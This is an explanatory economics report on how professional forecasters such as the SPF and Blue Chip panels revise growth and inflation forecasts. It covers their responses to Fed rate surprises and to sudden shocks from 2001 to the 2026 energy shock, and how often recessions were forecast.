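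Inflation forecasts give this objection some support. Angeletos and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.53 for the SPF's median inflation forecast over 1968–2017, but only 0.29 from 1984 onwards. The slope for individual forecasters was 0.14 over the whole period and −0.26 from 1984. The large estimates for inflation therefore depend heavily on the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation surged and the Fed then brought it down. The slopes for unemployment forecasts differed much less, at 0.74 over the whole period and 0.81 from 1984.

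Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found that rigidity changed over time, but in their results it fell across SPF variables until about 1983–84 and then rose as the economy became calmer. They suggest that forecasters pay less attention when the economy is more stable.

Changing slopes also make it harder to call forecasters irrational. Researchers can see from fifty years of data that forecasters should have revised more in the 1970s, but a forecaster in 1975 had only a few years of SPF results and could not have known that the pattern would last.

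Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the numbers that people forecast. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, asked participants to predict random series whose behaviour never changed. They still overreacted to the most recent observation, so unstable relationships can't be the whole explanation. They overreacted more when a series was less persistent and when they predicted further ahead. GDP growth is much less persistent than unemployment, which may be why individual SPF panelists overreact when forecasting growth but not unemployment.

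## How do growth forecasts react to rising interest rates?

Forecasters usually expect slower growth after the Fed tightens policy. Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so people and companies spend less. But in months when the Fed set rates higher than financial markets had expected, the Blue Chip panel often raised its growth forecast.

### How higher rates slow growth

The Fed controls only a very short-term rate, but mortgage and corporate borrowing rates partly reflect where lenders expect that rate to go. When these borrowing rates rise, fewer people buy or build homes, and companies drop projects that no longer earn enough to cover the interest. Share prices tend to fall, which makes shareholders poorer. The dollar tends to rise, which makes American exports more expensive abroad.

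Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the stated (nominal) rate minus expected inflation. A company that borrows at 5% and expects prices to rise by 3% pays about 2% in real terms. If the interest rate and expected inflation both rise by one percentage point, the company's real borrowing cost stays the same.

Higher interest rates take time to slow growth, partly because builders finish the houses they have started and many borrowers have fixed-rate loans. Using US data for 1968 to 1995, Ball and Croushore (2001), in *Expectations and the Effects of Monetary Policy*, estimated that a one-point rise in the real federal funds rate lowered growth by a total of 1.1 percentage points over two years, mostly in the first year. Inflation fell only after two to three years.

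Forecasters can revise their growth forecasts before interest rates rise. Someone who expects the Fed to raise rates in June can lower the growth forecast in March, and then has no reason to change it in June if the Fed does as expected. To see how forecasters respond to a rate decision, researchers therefore need to isolate the unexpected part.

### Measuring a monetary surprise

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's interest rates, has eight scheduled meetings a year. Futures prices show what interest rate traders expect. If those prices imply a rate of 4.25% just before an announcement and 4.30% just after it, the monetary surprise is 0.05 percentage points. If the FOMC raises rates by half a percentage point and traders fully expected it, the surprise is zero.

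*High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2013) measured the change in interest rates from 10 minutes before each Federal Reserve announcement to 20 minutes after it, because little other news arrives in half an hour. Estimates based on a whole day were much less reliable because interest rates also moved for unrelated reasons.

Nakamura and Steinsson combined five interest rates: the federal funds rate after the current Fed meeting and after the next one, and three-month rates two, three and four quarters ahead. The later rates matter because the Fed often surprises markets with what it says about future decisions. The resulting measure is a weighted average that captures as much of the five rates' common movement as possible, scaled so that a one-point surprise raises the yield on one-year government debt by one point.

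The surprise can have the opposite sign from the decision. In June 2003 the Fed cut rates by less than markets had expected, which counts as a surprise tightening. The half-point cut in March 2001 is harder to classify. Many investors had hoped for three quarters of a point, so the immediate surprise was a tightening. But traders then bet on deeper cuts in the following months, and the combined measure showed an easing.

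Most surprises are tiny. Their standard deviation in Nakamura and Steinsson's data is only about 0.05 points.

### Growth forecasts that rise after a tightening

Nakamura and Steinsson compared these surprises with changes in the Blue Chip panel's mean growth forecast. They estimated

$$R_t = \phi + \theta s_t + \eta_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the monetary surprise and $R_t$ is that month's revision to the forecast of average growth over the next three quarters. If higher rates simply slow the economy, $\theta$ should be negative.

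Their estimate was +1.01, with a standard error of 0.32, based on 120 scheduled announcements between 1995 and 2014, excluding those from the worst of the financial crisis. A typical surprise tightening of 0.05 percentage points therefore went with an increase of about 0.05 percentage points in the growth forecast. The increase is small, but a tightening would be expected to lower the forecast.

The regression relates a surprise that happens within half an hour to a revision that reflects everything forecasters learned between one monthly survey and the next.

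### Did the Fed reveal good news, or react to it?

Nakamura and Steinsson argue that forecasters learn about the economy from the Fed. When the Fed unexpectedly raises rates, forecasters may conclude that it expects a stronger economy than they do, and raise their own forecasts. Economists call this the Fed information effect. The Fed has almost no data that the public lacks, but it employs a large staff of economists to interpret the data. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that a well-known stock analyst can move a company's share price by reinterpreting public information, so the Fed's interpretation might similarly change beliefs about the whole economy.

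They also compared the Blue Chip forecasts with the Greenbook, the forecast that Fed staff prepare for each FOMC meeting and publish years later. Surprise tightenings were more common when the staff were more optimistic than the Blue Chip panel, and the gap tended to narrow afterwards.

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, argue that forecasters and the Fed were responding to the same public news. The Blue Chip panel submits its forecasts in the first few days of a month, and the FOMC announcement comes around the 17th on average. In between, the government often publishes its employment report and figures for inflation and retail sales. Strong data lead forecasters to expect more growth and lead the Fed to set higher rates. If the Fed responds more strongly than markets expected, the result is also a surprise tightening.

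The invented example below has two months with good news and two with bad news. Each surprise lowers the growth forecast by 0.6 times its size, as standard theory would suggest. All figures are in percentage points.

| Month | Effect of news on the forecast | Monetary surprise | Effect of the surprise on the forecast | Total revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| B | +0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
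| C | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| D | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Regressing forecast revisions on surprises gives a slope of +1.0, close to Nakamura and Steinsson's estimate, even though every surprise tightening in the table lowers the forecast. Comparing A with B, where the news was equally good, gives the correct slope of −0.6.

This explanation requires markets to keep misjudging how the Fed responds to data. If traders knew exactly how it responds, they would adjust interest rates as soon as the data came out, and public news couldn't predict the surprise. Bauer and Swanson found that news available before the meeting explained about 20% of the variation in surprises. For example, a 10% rise in share prices over the previous 13 weeks predicted a surprise tightening of about 0.015 points. Changes in the compensation investors demand for risk could also make surprises predictable,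 but Bauer and Swanson cite estimates that these changes are too small to do so.

### Testing the two explanations

Bauer and Swanson repeated the original regression, reran it over a longer period, and then added controls for economic news, including employment, GDP, inflation and share prices.

| Estimate | Announcements | Effect of a one-point surprise on the growth forecast (points) | Standard error |
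|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and Steinsson, 1995–2014 | 120 | +1.01 | 0.32 |
| Bauer and Swanson's replication | 120 | +0.92 | 0.38 |
| Bauer and Swanson, 1990–2019, no news controls | 217 | +0.33 | 0.30 |
| Bauer and Swanson, 1990–2019, with news controls | 217 | −0.59 | 0.26 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same announcements. Much of the drop from +0.92 to +0.33 comes from using different announcements, since the longer sample includes the financial crisis and unscheduled meetings. Adding the news controls then makes the estimate negative. This estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to −0.1.

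News also explains far more of the variation in growth revisions than surprises do. In the longer sample, the news variables alone explained 40%, surprises alone about 1%, and the two together 42%.

In July 2019, Bauer and Swanson also surveyed the chief economists of all 52 firms on the Blue Chip panel and received 36 replies. The table shows how respondents said they would change their growth forecasts after an unexpectedly tight decision on the federal funds rate.

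| Response | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Lower the forecast | 18 |
| Leave it unchanged | 13 |
| Depends on other factors | 5 |
| Raise it | 0 |

Many forecasters said they rarely revised their forecasts after FOMC announcements, because committee members usually signal decisions in speeches beforehand. Some treated a surprise as a mistake that the Fed would later have to reverse. Of the 34 who answered a question about the Fed's published economic projections, 24 said they didn't revise in response, and one wrote, "I trust my outlook more than the Fed's".

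Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that people who sell forecasts may not like to admit that they learn from a competitor. They promised the forecasters confidentiality, which removes the incentive to advertise but does not prevent overconfidence. The answers also describe what forecasters think they do, which may differ from what they do.

Financial markets provide a test that doesn't rely on forecasters' own accounts. If some announcements had revealed good news about the economy, share prices should have fallen less after those surprise tightenings, or even risen. Bauer and Swanson examined the ten announcements that contributed most to the original positive result. In this group, a surprise tightening of 0.1 percentage points lowered share prices by about 0.8%, compared with 0.7% for the other 110 announcements. The dollar also responded similarly in both groups.

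Forecasters probably couldn't have learned much from the Fed's forecasts, either, because those forecasts were not much more accurate than their own. Christina and David Romer found that the Fed forecast both inflation and output better than commercial forecasters between 1970 and 1991. But D'Agostino and Whelan found that in 1992–2001 the Fed did better only on inflation at very short horizons, and Bauer and Swanson found the Fed's Greenbook forecasts and the Blue Chip forecasts almost equally accurate. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out an information effect, though, because a forecaster can still learn from someone who is no more accurate overall but makes different mistakes.

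Together, these tests favour Bauer and Swanson's explanation. The Greenbook evidence fits it too, because the Fed's staff may have finished their forecasts after seeing data that the Blue Chip panel had not. A small information effect could still exist, hidden by the larger effect of higher rates. Five of the 36 forecasters said their response depended on circumstances, and one said it would depend on whether the Fed knew something. The tests also cover only FOMC announcements, and forecasters may learn more from speeches.

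### Do forecasters allow enough for tightening?

Forecasters may revise in the right direction and still misjudge how much a tightening will slow the economy. Ball and Croushore tested this with SPF forecasts from the fourth quarter of 1968 to the second quarter of 1995. They used every change in the real federal funds rate, expected or not, because forecasters could see the change before they answered the survey.

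For each round of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the researchers compared three figures for growth over the next four quarters: actual growth, the SPF's mean forecast, and a simple statistical forecast based only on past growth. The statistical forecast was the baseline, an estimate of growth without a change in policy. They then estimated how far a rise in the real interest rate moved actual growth and the SPF forecast away from that baseline.

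A one-point rise in interest rates lowered actual growth by 1.1 points over two years, but it lowered forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) by only about 0.5 points, leaving a forecast error of about 0.6 points. After large rate cuts, growth was usually higher than forecast, so forecasters underestimated the effects of both rate increases and cuts.

The Fed changes rates in response to the economy, so the errors might come from whatever the Fed was responding to. Ball and Croushore checked this by adding earlier surprises in output to the regression, which barely changed the result. Using the nominal rate also gave a similar result. Actual and expected inflation fell by almost the same amount after a tightening, so forecasters made no comparable mistake about inflation.

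The published version, Ball and Croushore (2003), reached the same conclusions. In *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, Croushore (2025) extended the test to 2018, using only the rate change over the previous year.

| SPF forecasts made | Effect of a one-point rise in the real rate on the forecast error (points) | Standard error | Share of error variation explained |
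|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 Q4 – 1995 Q2 | −0.464 | 0.143 | 20% |
| 1971 Q1 – 2018 Q4 | −0.365 | 0.092 | 10% |

The second estimate implies that if the real rate has risen by two points over the past year, growth over the next year will be about 0.7 points lower than the panel expects. The result still held with another 23 years of data, but it depends on how researchers measure policy. When Croushore used the yield spread instead, the relationship disappeared in this regression, although it appeared in others.

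The effect also changes over time. Ball and Croushore split their sample in 1979, when the Fed changed how it conducted policy, and again in 1986. In all three periods, tightening predicted lower growth than forecasters expected. After 1986, however, forecast errors were correlated with rate changes from the year before last instead of the past year. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the relationship was constant.

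### Can anyone use these errors to improve the forecasts?

A pattern found in decades of data may be no help to someone forecasting next year's growth. Croushore tested this by putting an imaginary researcher at successive dates with only the information available then. The researcher estimates from the previous five or ten years how changes in policy have affected the SPF's errors, then uses that estimate to correct the latest forecast:

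$$\text{corrected forecast} = \text{SPF forecast} + \hat\beta \times \text{change in policy}.$$

In an earlier version of the paper, Croushore (2024) tried 504 variations on this method, combining three measures of policy with different horizons, sample lengths, data vintages and sizes of correction. None produced a statistically significant improvement. The corrected forecasts were worse than the originals in 94% of cases, and significantly worse in about 11%.

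The June 2025 version uses a simpler correction and reports 112 variations. The corrections made forecasts worse in 71 cases, left them unchanged in 28 and slightly improved them in 13. None of the improvements was statistically significant or reduced the typical error by as much as 2%. The correction closest to Ball and Croushore's original finding increased the typical error in forecasts of growth over the next year by 2.5% with ten years of data and by 6.4% with five.

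The corrections fail largely because $\hat\beta$ keeps changing. By the time the researcher has enough data to estimate the effect, it may have shrunk or shifted to a different horizon.

The failed attempts to correct the forecasts show that a forecaster with the same data couldn't easily have done better. But Croushore goes too far in concluding that the evidence doesn't support theories in which forecasters take in information late or imperfectly. Forecasters could respond too weakly to policy in most decades, by amounts that vary too much for anyone to correct in time.

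### Applying this to 2022

Between the SPF rounds of February and November 2022, the Fed raised its target range by 3.75 percentage points and the panel cut its growth forecast for 2023 by two points. Bauer and Swanson's coefficient of −0.59 applies only to the unexpected part of a Fed decision. The largest surprise among the ten influential announcements was about 0.14 points, and most of the 3.75 points can't have been a surprise on the days the Fed announced them. Multiplying the full 3.75 points by the coefficient gives a cut of 2.2 points, which is close to the actual cut only by coincidence.

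Adding up only the surprises from each meeting would be the opposite mistake, because during a long tightening forecasters learn about future rates mainly between meetings, from inflation reports and speeches. Suppose they expect rates to peak at 2%, then change that to 4% after a bad inflation report. They should lower their growth forecasts at once. If the Fed then raises rates to 4% exactly as they now expect, every announcement surprise is zero, even though the tightening has had a large effect on their forecasts.

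This also helps explain why growth forecasts could recover in 2023 while rates were still rising. Forecasters had no new reason to cut their forecasts in response to rate rises they had already allowed for.

The positive relationship that Nakamura and Steinsson found between interest rates and growth forecasts was unlikely to appear in 2022. They argue that the Fed's decisions give forecasters new information only when they reflect its private view of the economy, and in 2022 the Fed was responding largely to high inflation that everyone could see. Bauer and Swanson's explanation leads to the same expectation, because strong growth news raises both interest rates and growth forecasts, but high inflation can raise interest rates while making forecasters more pessimistic about growth.

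Adjusting the November 2022 SPF forecast using Ball and Croushore's finding would have made it less accurate. In their regression with nominal rates, growth was 0.4 points lower relative to the SPF forecast for each point the federal funds rate had risen over the previous year. In the third quarter of 2022, the rate was a little over two points higher than a year earlier. The November panel's quarterly medians implied growth of 0.8% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, and the adjustment would have reduced that to about zero. The BEA's first estimates for the four quarters of 2023 imply growth of about 2.9%.

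If expected inflation had also risen, using real rates would have made the correction somewhat smaller, but still in the wrong direction. One year doesn't disprove a relationship estimated over almost five decades, especially when changes in the real rate explained only a tenth of the variation in forecast errors. But forecasters who had tried to correct for the earlier errors would have been even more pessimistic in November 2022.

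## Do forecasters react differently to sudden shocks?

In August 2001, professional forecasters expected US GDP in the first quarter of 2002 to be about 2% higher than a year earlier. In October, a few weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, they expected it to be 0.5% lower. Consensus Economics had run a special survey after the attacks, and the panel cut its forecast by 2.5 percentage points between one survey and the next. By February 2002 it had reversed much of the cut. Growth over those four quarters was about 1.6%, according to the BEA's first figures.

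Panels of forecasters seem to revise faster when a shock is large and everyone sees it at once, but a fast revision can be too big.

### Why a visible shock should speed up revisions

In the sticky-information model, the same share of forecasters updates every quarter, whatever has happened. If following the news takes effort, it is more realistic to assume that forecasters do it when something important happens. They would then all update at once after a large, visible shock, so the average forecast would adjust fully in one survey instead of over several.

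A downturn that builds slowly, by contrast, arrives as a series of small disappointments, none of which may seem to justify a new forecast.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko examined this question using SPF forecasts since 1969. They estimated information rigidity separately for each quarter, then traced how it changed after a recession began. It stayed high at first, then fell until they could no longer distinguish it from zero one to two years after the recession began. It remained low for about two years before rising again.

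The panel adjusted quickly too late for this to be of much use. On average, it was still adjusting slowly in the quarters when a recession was beginning. Many of the recessions had ended by the time it sped up, since four of the seven US recessions in the sample were over within a year.

Attention is only one possible reason for the change. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also mention that forecasters may not know which model of the economy is right and may give more weight to those that predict worse outcomes. They would then respond quickly to bad news and slowly to good news.

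### The evidence from 11 September

The September 11 attacks allow a sharper test because no forecaster could have missed them. Coibion and Gorodnichenko reran their regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions, allowing the slope to differ in the three quarters from the last quarter of 2001 through the second quarter of 2002.

| Forecasts | Slope in other quarters | Slope after the attacks |
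|---|---|---|
| SPF, 5 variables, 1968–2010 | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| SPF, 13 variables, 1982–2010 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| Consensus Economics, 12 countries, 1989–2010 | 0.74 | −0.09 |

In the twelve-country data, the slope after the attacks is indistinguishable from zero, so the usual underreaction disappeared. In the United States it is significantly negative, a sign of overreaction. A slope of −0.48 means that after a one-point cut, the outcome was on average about half a point higher than the new forecast. The sticky-information model can't produce a negative slope, because even if every forecaster updates immediately, the slope only falls to zero.

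The first row uses 3,240 observations, but only about 60 come from the three quarters after the attacks, and all 60 reflect the same event. The US economy had also been in recession since March 2001, so rigidity might have been falling anyway. The Fed cut its target rate from 3.5% to 1.75% between the attacks and the end of the year, so some of the apparent overreaction may have come from forecasters who predicted the damage correctly but not the Fed's response. The panel also cut its industrial production forecasts sharply, but those forecasts hardly changed between October and February.

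Scott Baker, Tucker McElroy and Xuguang Sheng (2020), in *Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks*, avoided relying on a single event by studying natural disasters in 54 countries. Earthquakes and floods are useful because the state of the economy doesn't cause them. Information rigidity fell significantly after large disasters. Disagreement fell among forecasters who normally revised rarely, as they caught up with the news, but rose among those who normally followed the news closely, because they already knew the facts and had to guess how long the damage would last.

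### Small news and extreme news

The size of a shock may matter as well as its visibility. The best evidence comes from forecasts of company sales, where extreme news is common enough to study. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) uses 63,601 consensus forecasts by stock analysts for companies in the major share indexes. It sorts the revisions by size into 100 groups and calculates the average forecast error in each.

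For small and moderate revisions, forecast errors had the same sign as the revisions, which indicates underreaction. For the largest revisions in either direction, the relationship reversed. The larger the upward revision, the further sales then fell short of the forecast. The pattern held inside and outside the United States and in most industries.

The explanation Larsen-Hallock and colleagues propose is that sales growth has a lasting part, which moves moderately, and a temporary part, which is occasionally enormous. An extreme result is therefore probably temporary, but analysts apply the same rule to all results. Suppose half of an ordinary surprise carries over to the next year but only a tenth of an extreme one, and analysts assume 40% for both:

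| Surprise in this year's growth (points) | Correct revision for next year | Analysts' revision | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | Too small by 0.2 |
| −10 | −1.0 | −4.0 | Too large by 3.0 |

The 40% rule is a compromise that is too low for ordinary news because the analysts have adjusted it to limit their mistakes after extreme news.

This may not carry over to GDP. Analysts may not know why a company's sales collapsed, whereas forecasters knew why GDP collapsed in 2020. There are also far too few extreme quarters of GDP growth to repeat the test.

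### 2008, a slow downturn with a sudden middle

The recession that began in December 2007 is the usual example of a slow downturn. In August 2008, eight months into it, the SPF panel still expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% in the last quarter of the year. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. In November the panel expected GDP to fall at a 2.9% rate for that quarter. The BEA first estimated the fall at 3.8% and later revised it to a much larger figure.

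In February 2009 the panel cut its first-quarter forecast by another 4.1 points, to −5.2%. This revision was as large as the one that first followed the bankruptcy, but the forecast was still too high, as the BEA first reported −6.1%. News of the bankruptcy was available to everybody within hours, but it took months to learn how far lending, trade and employment would fall. How quickly forecasters revise seems to depend on how visible a shock's consequences are.

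### Spring 2020

Governments closed shops, schools and borders in March 2020 to slow the spread of Covid-19. The SPF panel had predicted in February that GDP would grow by 2.0% that year, but in May it predicted a fall of 5.6%. It also expected GDP to shrink at an annual rate of 32.2% in the second quarter, or about 9.3% from the previous quarter. The BEA's first estimate was a decline at an annual rate of 32.9%.

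A current-quarter forecast that close, for the largest quarterly fall on record, shows that little rigidity was left. The survey's timing also helped, because by the time the panel responded, half the quarter was over and the government had reported the loss of more than 20 million jobs in April.

Forecasting the rebound was harder. In May the panel expected annualised growth of 10.6% in the third quarter, and in August it expected 19.1%. The first estimate was 33.1%. GDP for the whole year fell by 3.5% on the first estimate, two percentage points less than the panel had expected in May. Panelists did not extrapolate the collapse, because they knew that reopening would raise output, but they still expected too much of the collapse to last. In May they couldn't know how much more support the government would provide or how the virus would spread.

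### The tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The SPF panel cut its forecast for 2025 growth from 2.4% in February to 1.4% in May. The table shows its forecasts from then on. The anxious index has the same horizon in each row, so its values are comparable across rows.

| SPF round | Median growth forecast for 2025 (%) | Median growth forecast for 2026 (%) | Anxious index (%) |
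|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 | – | 36.1 |
| August 2025 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 29.6 |
| November 2025 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 24.0 |
| March 2026 | – | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| May 2026 | – | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| August 2026 | – | 2.1 | 20.0 |

The panel had reversed half of the cut by November, when the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) raised the forecasts for both years by 0.2 points. The panel had also lowered its estimate of the risk that GDP would fall in the third quarter of 2025, from 36.1% in May to 22.8% in August, according to the Philadelphia Fed. The BEA then reported third-quarter growth of 4.3%.

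NABE's forecasters also raised their median growth forecast, from 1.3% in June to 1.8% in October and 2% in November, according to CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth sticky inflation in 2026* (2025). They raised it because they expected more consumer spending and business investment, not because they had changed their minds about tariffs. Nearly all of the 42 respondents in November thought the new import taxes would slow growth by a quarter of a percentage point or more, and they named tariffs as the greatest risk to the economy.

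Judged against its November forecast, the SPF panel cut its 2025 forecast by twice as much as it should have. But the shock itself got smaller, so the panel didn't necessarily overreact. A week after announcing the tariffs, the president suspended most of them for 90 days. On 12 May, too late for the panel's May answers, the United States and China agreed to lower their tariffs on each other. A forecaster who correctly judged the effect of the tariffs in force in early May would also have had to raise the forecast later. Gascon (2025), in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, judged in December that forecasts for 2025 had so far been "rather accurate".

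### The energy shock of 2026

Briefs' *Top Forecasters Just More Than Doubled Their Inflation Forecast* (2026) reported that energy prices surged after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. The SPF's first round of the year came out on 6 March, according to EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2026). On the survey's usual schedule, panelists would have received the questionnaire around 20 February and returned it by about 3 March. The attack therefore probably came while they were still answering, so the March forecasts are an imperfect pre-shock baseline.

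The March forecasts show little trace of a war. The panel raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 1.8 to 2.5% and expected consumer prices to rise at an annual rate of 2.7% in the second quarter. In May it had these expectations, according to the Philadelphia Fed:

| Quarter | Inflation, March (%) | Inflation, May (%) | Growth, March (%) | Growth, May (%) | Risk of a fall, March (%) | Risk of a fall, May (%) |
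|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Q2 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 20.9 | 17.9 |
| 2026 Q3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 21.9 | 25.1 |
| 2026 Q4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| 2027 Q1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 23.6 | 25.7 |

Panelists treated the shock as a single jump in prices. They more than doubled their inflation forecast for the current quarter but left the one for the end of the year unchanged. The current-quarter revision of 3.3 points, at an annual rate, adds about 0.8% to the price level. This accounts for nearly all of the increase in their inflation forecast for the year, from 2.6% to 3.5%. Their forecast for 2027 stayed at 2.5%.

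Growth forecasts moved much less. The panel cut growth in 2026 from 2.5 to 2.2%, and most of even that small cut had little to do with what it expected from then on. Its quarterly forecasts for the second, third and fourth quarters changed by 0, −0.1 and −0.4 points. These changes lower annual-average growth by only

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2\times 0.1}{4} + \frac{0.4}{4}\right) \approx 0.04 \text{ points}.$$

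The rest must mostly reflect weaker figures for the months before the survey. The cut to the 2027 growth forecast, from 2.1% to 1.9%, is better evidence of the shock's effect. Lower forecasts for late 2026 and early 2027 account for about 0.16 of that 0.2 percentage point cut.

The Philadelphia Fed's Livingston panel also barely changed its growth forecasts. In June it expected annualised growth of 2.0% in both halves of 2026, compared with 2.0% and 1.9% in December, before the war.

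One reason for the small revisions may be that the United States exports a lot of oil. In the presentation *The U.S. Economy*, the New York Fed's research director put the country's oil trade surplus from March to July at $39.3 billion (Athreya, 2026). Higher oil prices hurt American consumers, who spend about 3.9% of their budgets on energy goods, but also bring in money from abroad. A similar shock should hurt growth more in a country that imports its oil.

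### From August to December 2026

By August the panel was more optimistic about growth and raised its fourth-quarter forecast by more than it had cut it in May. It also lowered its forecast for unemployment over the following year from 4.5% to between 4.2% and 4.3%, according to the Philadelphia Fed.

Yet the annual growth forecast for 2026 slipped from 2.2% to 2.1%. Better forecasts for the second half should have added about 0.1 points, so weaker data for the first half must have outweighed them. Someone who followed only the annual forecast would have concluded that the outlook had worsened slightly over three months, although the Philadelphia Fed titled the survey "Forecasters Predict Higher Near-Term Growth".

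In May, the panel predicted second-quarter growth of 2.1%, close to the 2.2% that Athreya reported in October. Inflation was more persistent than a single jump would suggest. In August, consumer prices on the Fed's preferred measure were 3.4% higher than a year earlier, and 3.0% higher excluding food and energy, although tariffs also contributed.

The outlook was still favourable in the November round. The BEA's revised estimate of third-quarter growth was 4.3%, compared with the 2.5% expected in August. If nothing else changed, the difference would add about 0.2 points to growth for the year, taking it to roughly 2.3%. But growth was probably slowing by then. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a statistical estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. Inflation-adjusted retail sales and consumer spending had been almost flat for two months, according to Econbrowser's *Business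 Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), and employment looked weaker than output.

In the FT-Booth survey of 30 November, macroeconomists most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, Econbrowser reports. They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in spending on artificial intelligence.

### Speed, size and reversal

The next table compares the last forecast before each shock with the first one after it. The 2008 shock is the failure of Lehman Brothers.

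| Shock | Growth forecast for | Before (%) | After (%) | First estimate, or latest forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Four quarters to 2002 Q1 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| September 2008 | 2008 Q4, annual rate | 0.7 | −2.9 | −3.8 |
| March 2020 | 2020 | 2.0 | −5.6 | −3.5 |
| April 2025 | 2025 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 (November 2025) |
| February 2026 | 2026 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 (August 2026) |

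Forecasters seem to revise at a similar speed after sudden shocks. After the attacks, the lockdowns and the tariffs, the panels made their largest cut in the first survey and none of comparable size later. In 2008 and early 2009, by contrast, they kept cutting, as they did during 2022, when the SPF panel lowered its forecast for the following year in three surveys in a row. Quarterly surveys can't show much more than this. The first answers after the lockdowns came in May, so we can't know from them whether panelists took two days or two months to revise.

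The size of a revision depends on more than how dramatic the event is. The war in Iran was as visible as the tariffs, but it raised the anxious index by only 4 points, to 25.1%, well below the 36.1% of May 2025. The 0.3-point cut to the 2026 growth forecast was less than half as large as the increase the panel had made in March, when there was no well-known shock. Panelists evidently expected the war to affect prices more than output, and the growth data so far are consistent with that.

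The findings on reversals are the least certain. The first forecast after the shock was too pessimistic in 2001, 2020 and 2025 and too optimistic in 2008, while the 2026 revision is too small to classify. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least three out of four forecasts would be too pessimistic almost a third of the time. In all three cases where forecasts were too pessimistic, governments or the Fed also took steps after the survey that reduced the damage. Forecasters can't be blamed for leaving out decisions nobody had made yet, though after several such episodes they might reasonably expect some response.

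Labeling 2008 slow and 2001 sudden in hindsight is also a problem, because each combined a recession already under way with a shock on a particular day. The study of natural disasters provides the strongest evidence here that forecasters revise faster after sudden shocks, because it covers many events unrelated to the business cycle. The evidence that they then revise too much consists of one strong statistical result about GDP and related variables, from a single event, and a large study of company sales.

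## How often have recession forecasts been right?

Panels rarely forecast a recession before the year in which it happens, and more than half of the recessions they do forecast that early never happen. In the United States, the Survey of Professional Forecasters panel's probabilities of a fall in GDP are informative about the current quarter and the next one. Three or four quarters ahead, they are hardly higher before a fall in GDP than before a rise.

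### 153 recessions in 63 countries

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines the mean growth forecasts of Consensus Economics' panels for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which GDP fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12%. By this definition, the United States had recessions in 2008 and 2009 but not in 2001.

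A forecast counts as a recession call if it predicts growth below zero. A miss is a recession that forecasters didn't call, and a false alarm is a recession call that proved wrong. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from An and colleagues' counts.

| Date of forecast | Recessions called | Misses | False alarms | Share of recessions called | Share of calls that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
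| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 3% | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | 9% | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | 55% | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | 77% | 78% |

Most of the improvement came between October and April. By April, forecasters know roughly how the previous year ended, and annual-average growth depends heavily on the level of GDP at the start of the year. Many of the 84 correct April forecasts were therefore probably made after the slump had begun.

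In October of the recession year, with less than three months of the year left, the panels still missed 35 recessions. Some of these may have been close calls, since the list includes very small declines, such as Ukraine's in 2013, which rounds to zero. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were no better, missing 136 recessions in October of the year before and 40 in October of the recession year.

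By April of the recession year, the panels had forecast 25 of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 59 of the 83 since. They seem to have improved, but the higher success rate may reflect one unusually obvious global slump, since 40 of those 83 recessions happened in 2009, when the financial crisis was already several months old by April. Because so many of the recessions happened together, the full set of 153 provides far fewer than 153 independent tests.

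### Why calls are rare and early ones unreliable

A growth forecast averages over good and bad outcomes, so it can stay positive even when a forecaster is seriously worried. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession. If $p$ is the probability of a recession, expected growth is

$$3(1-p) - 2p = 3 - 5p,$$

which is negative only if $p$ is above 60%. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of a recession, more than three times the usual risk, should forecast growth of 1%. If the recession comes, that forecast counts as a miss. Forecasters seldom have evidence strong enough to justify 60% a year ahead, and for the panel's mean to fall below zero, many of them must have it at once.

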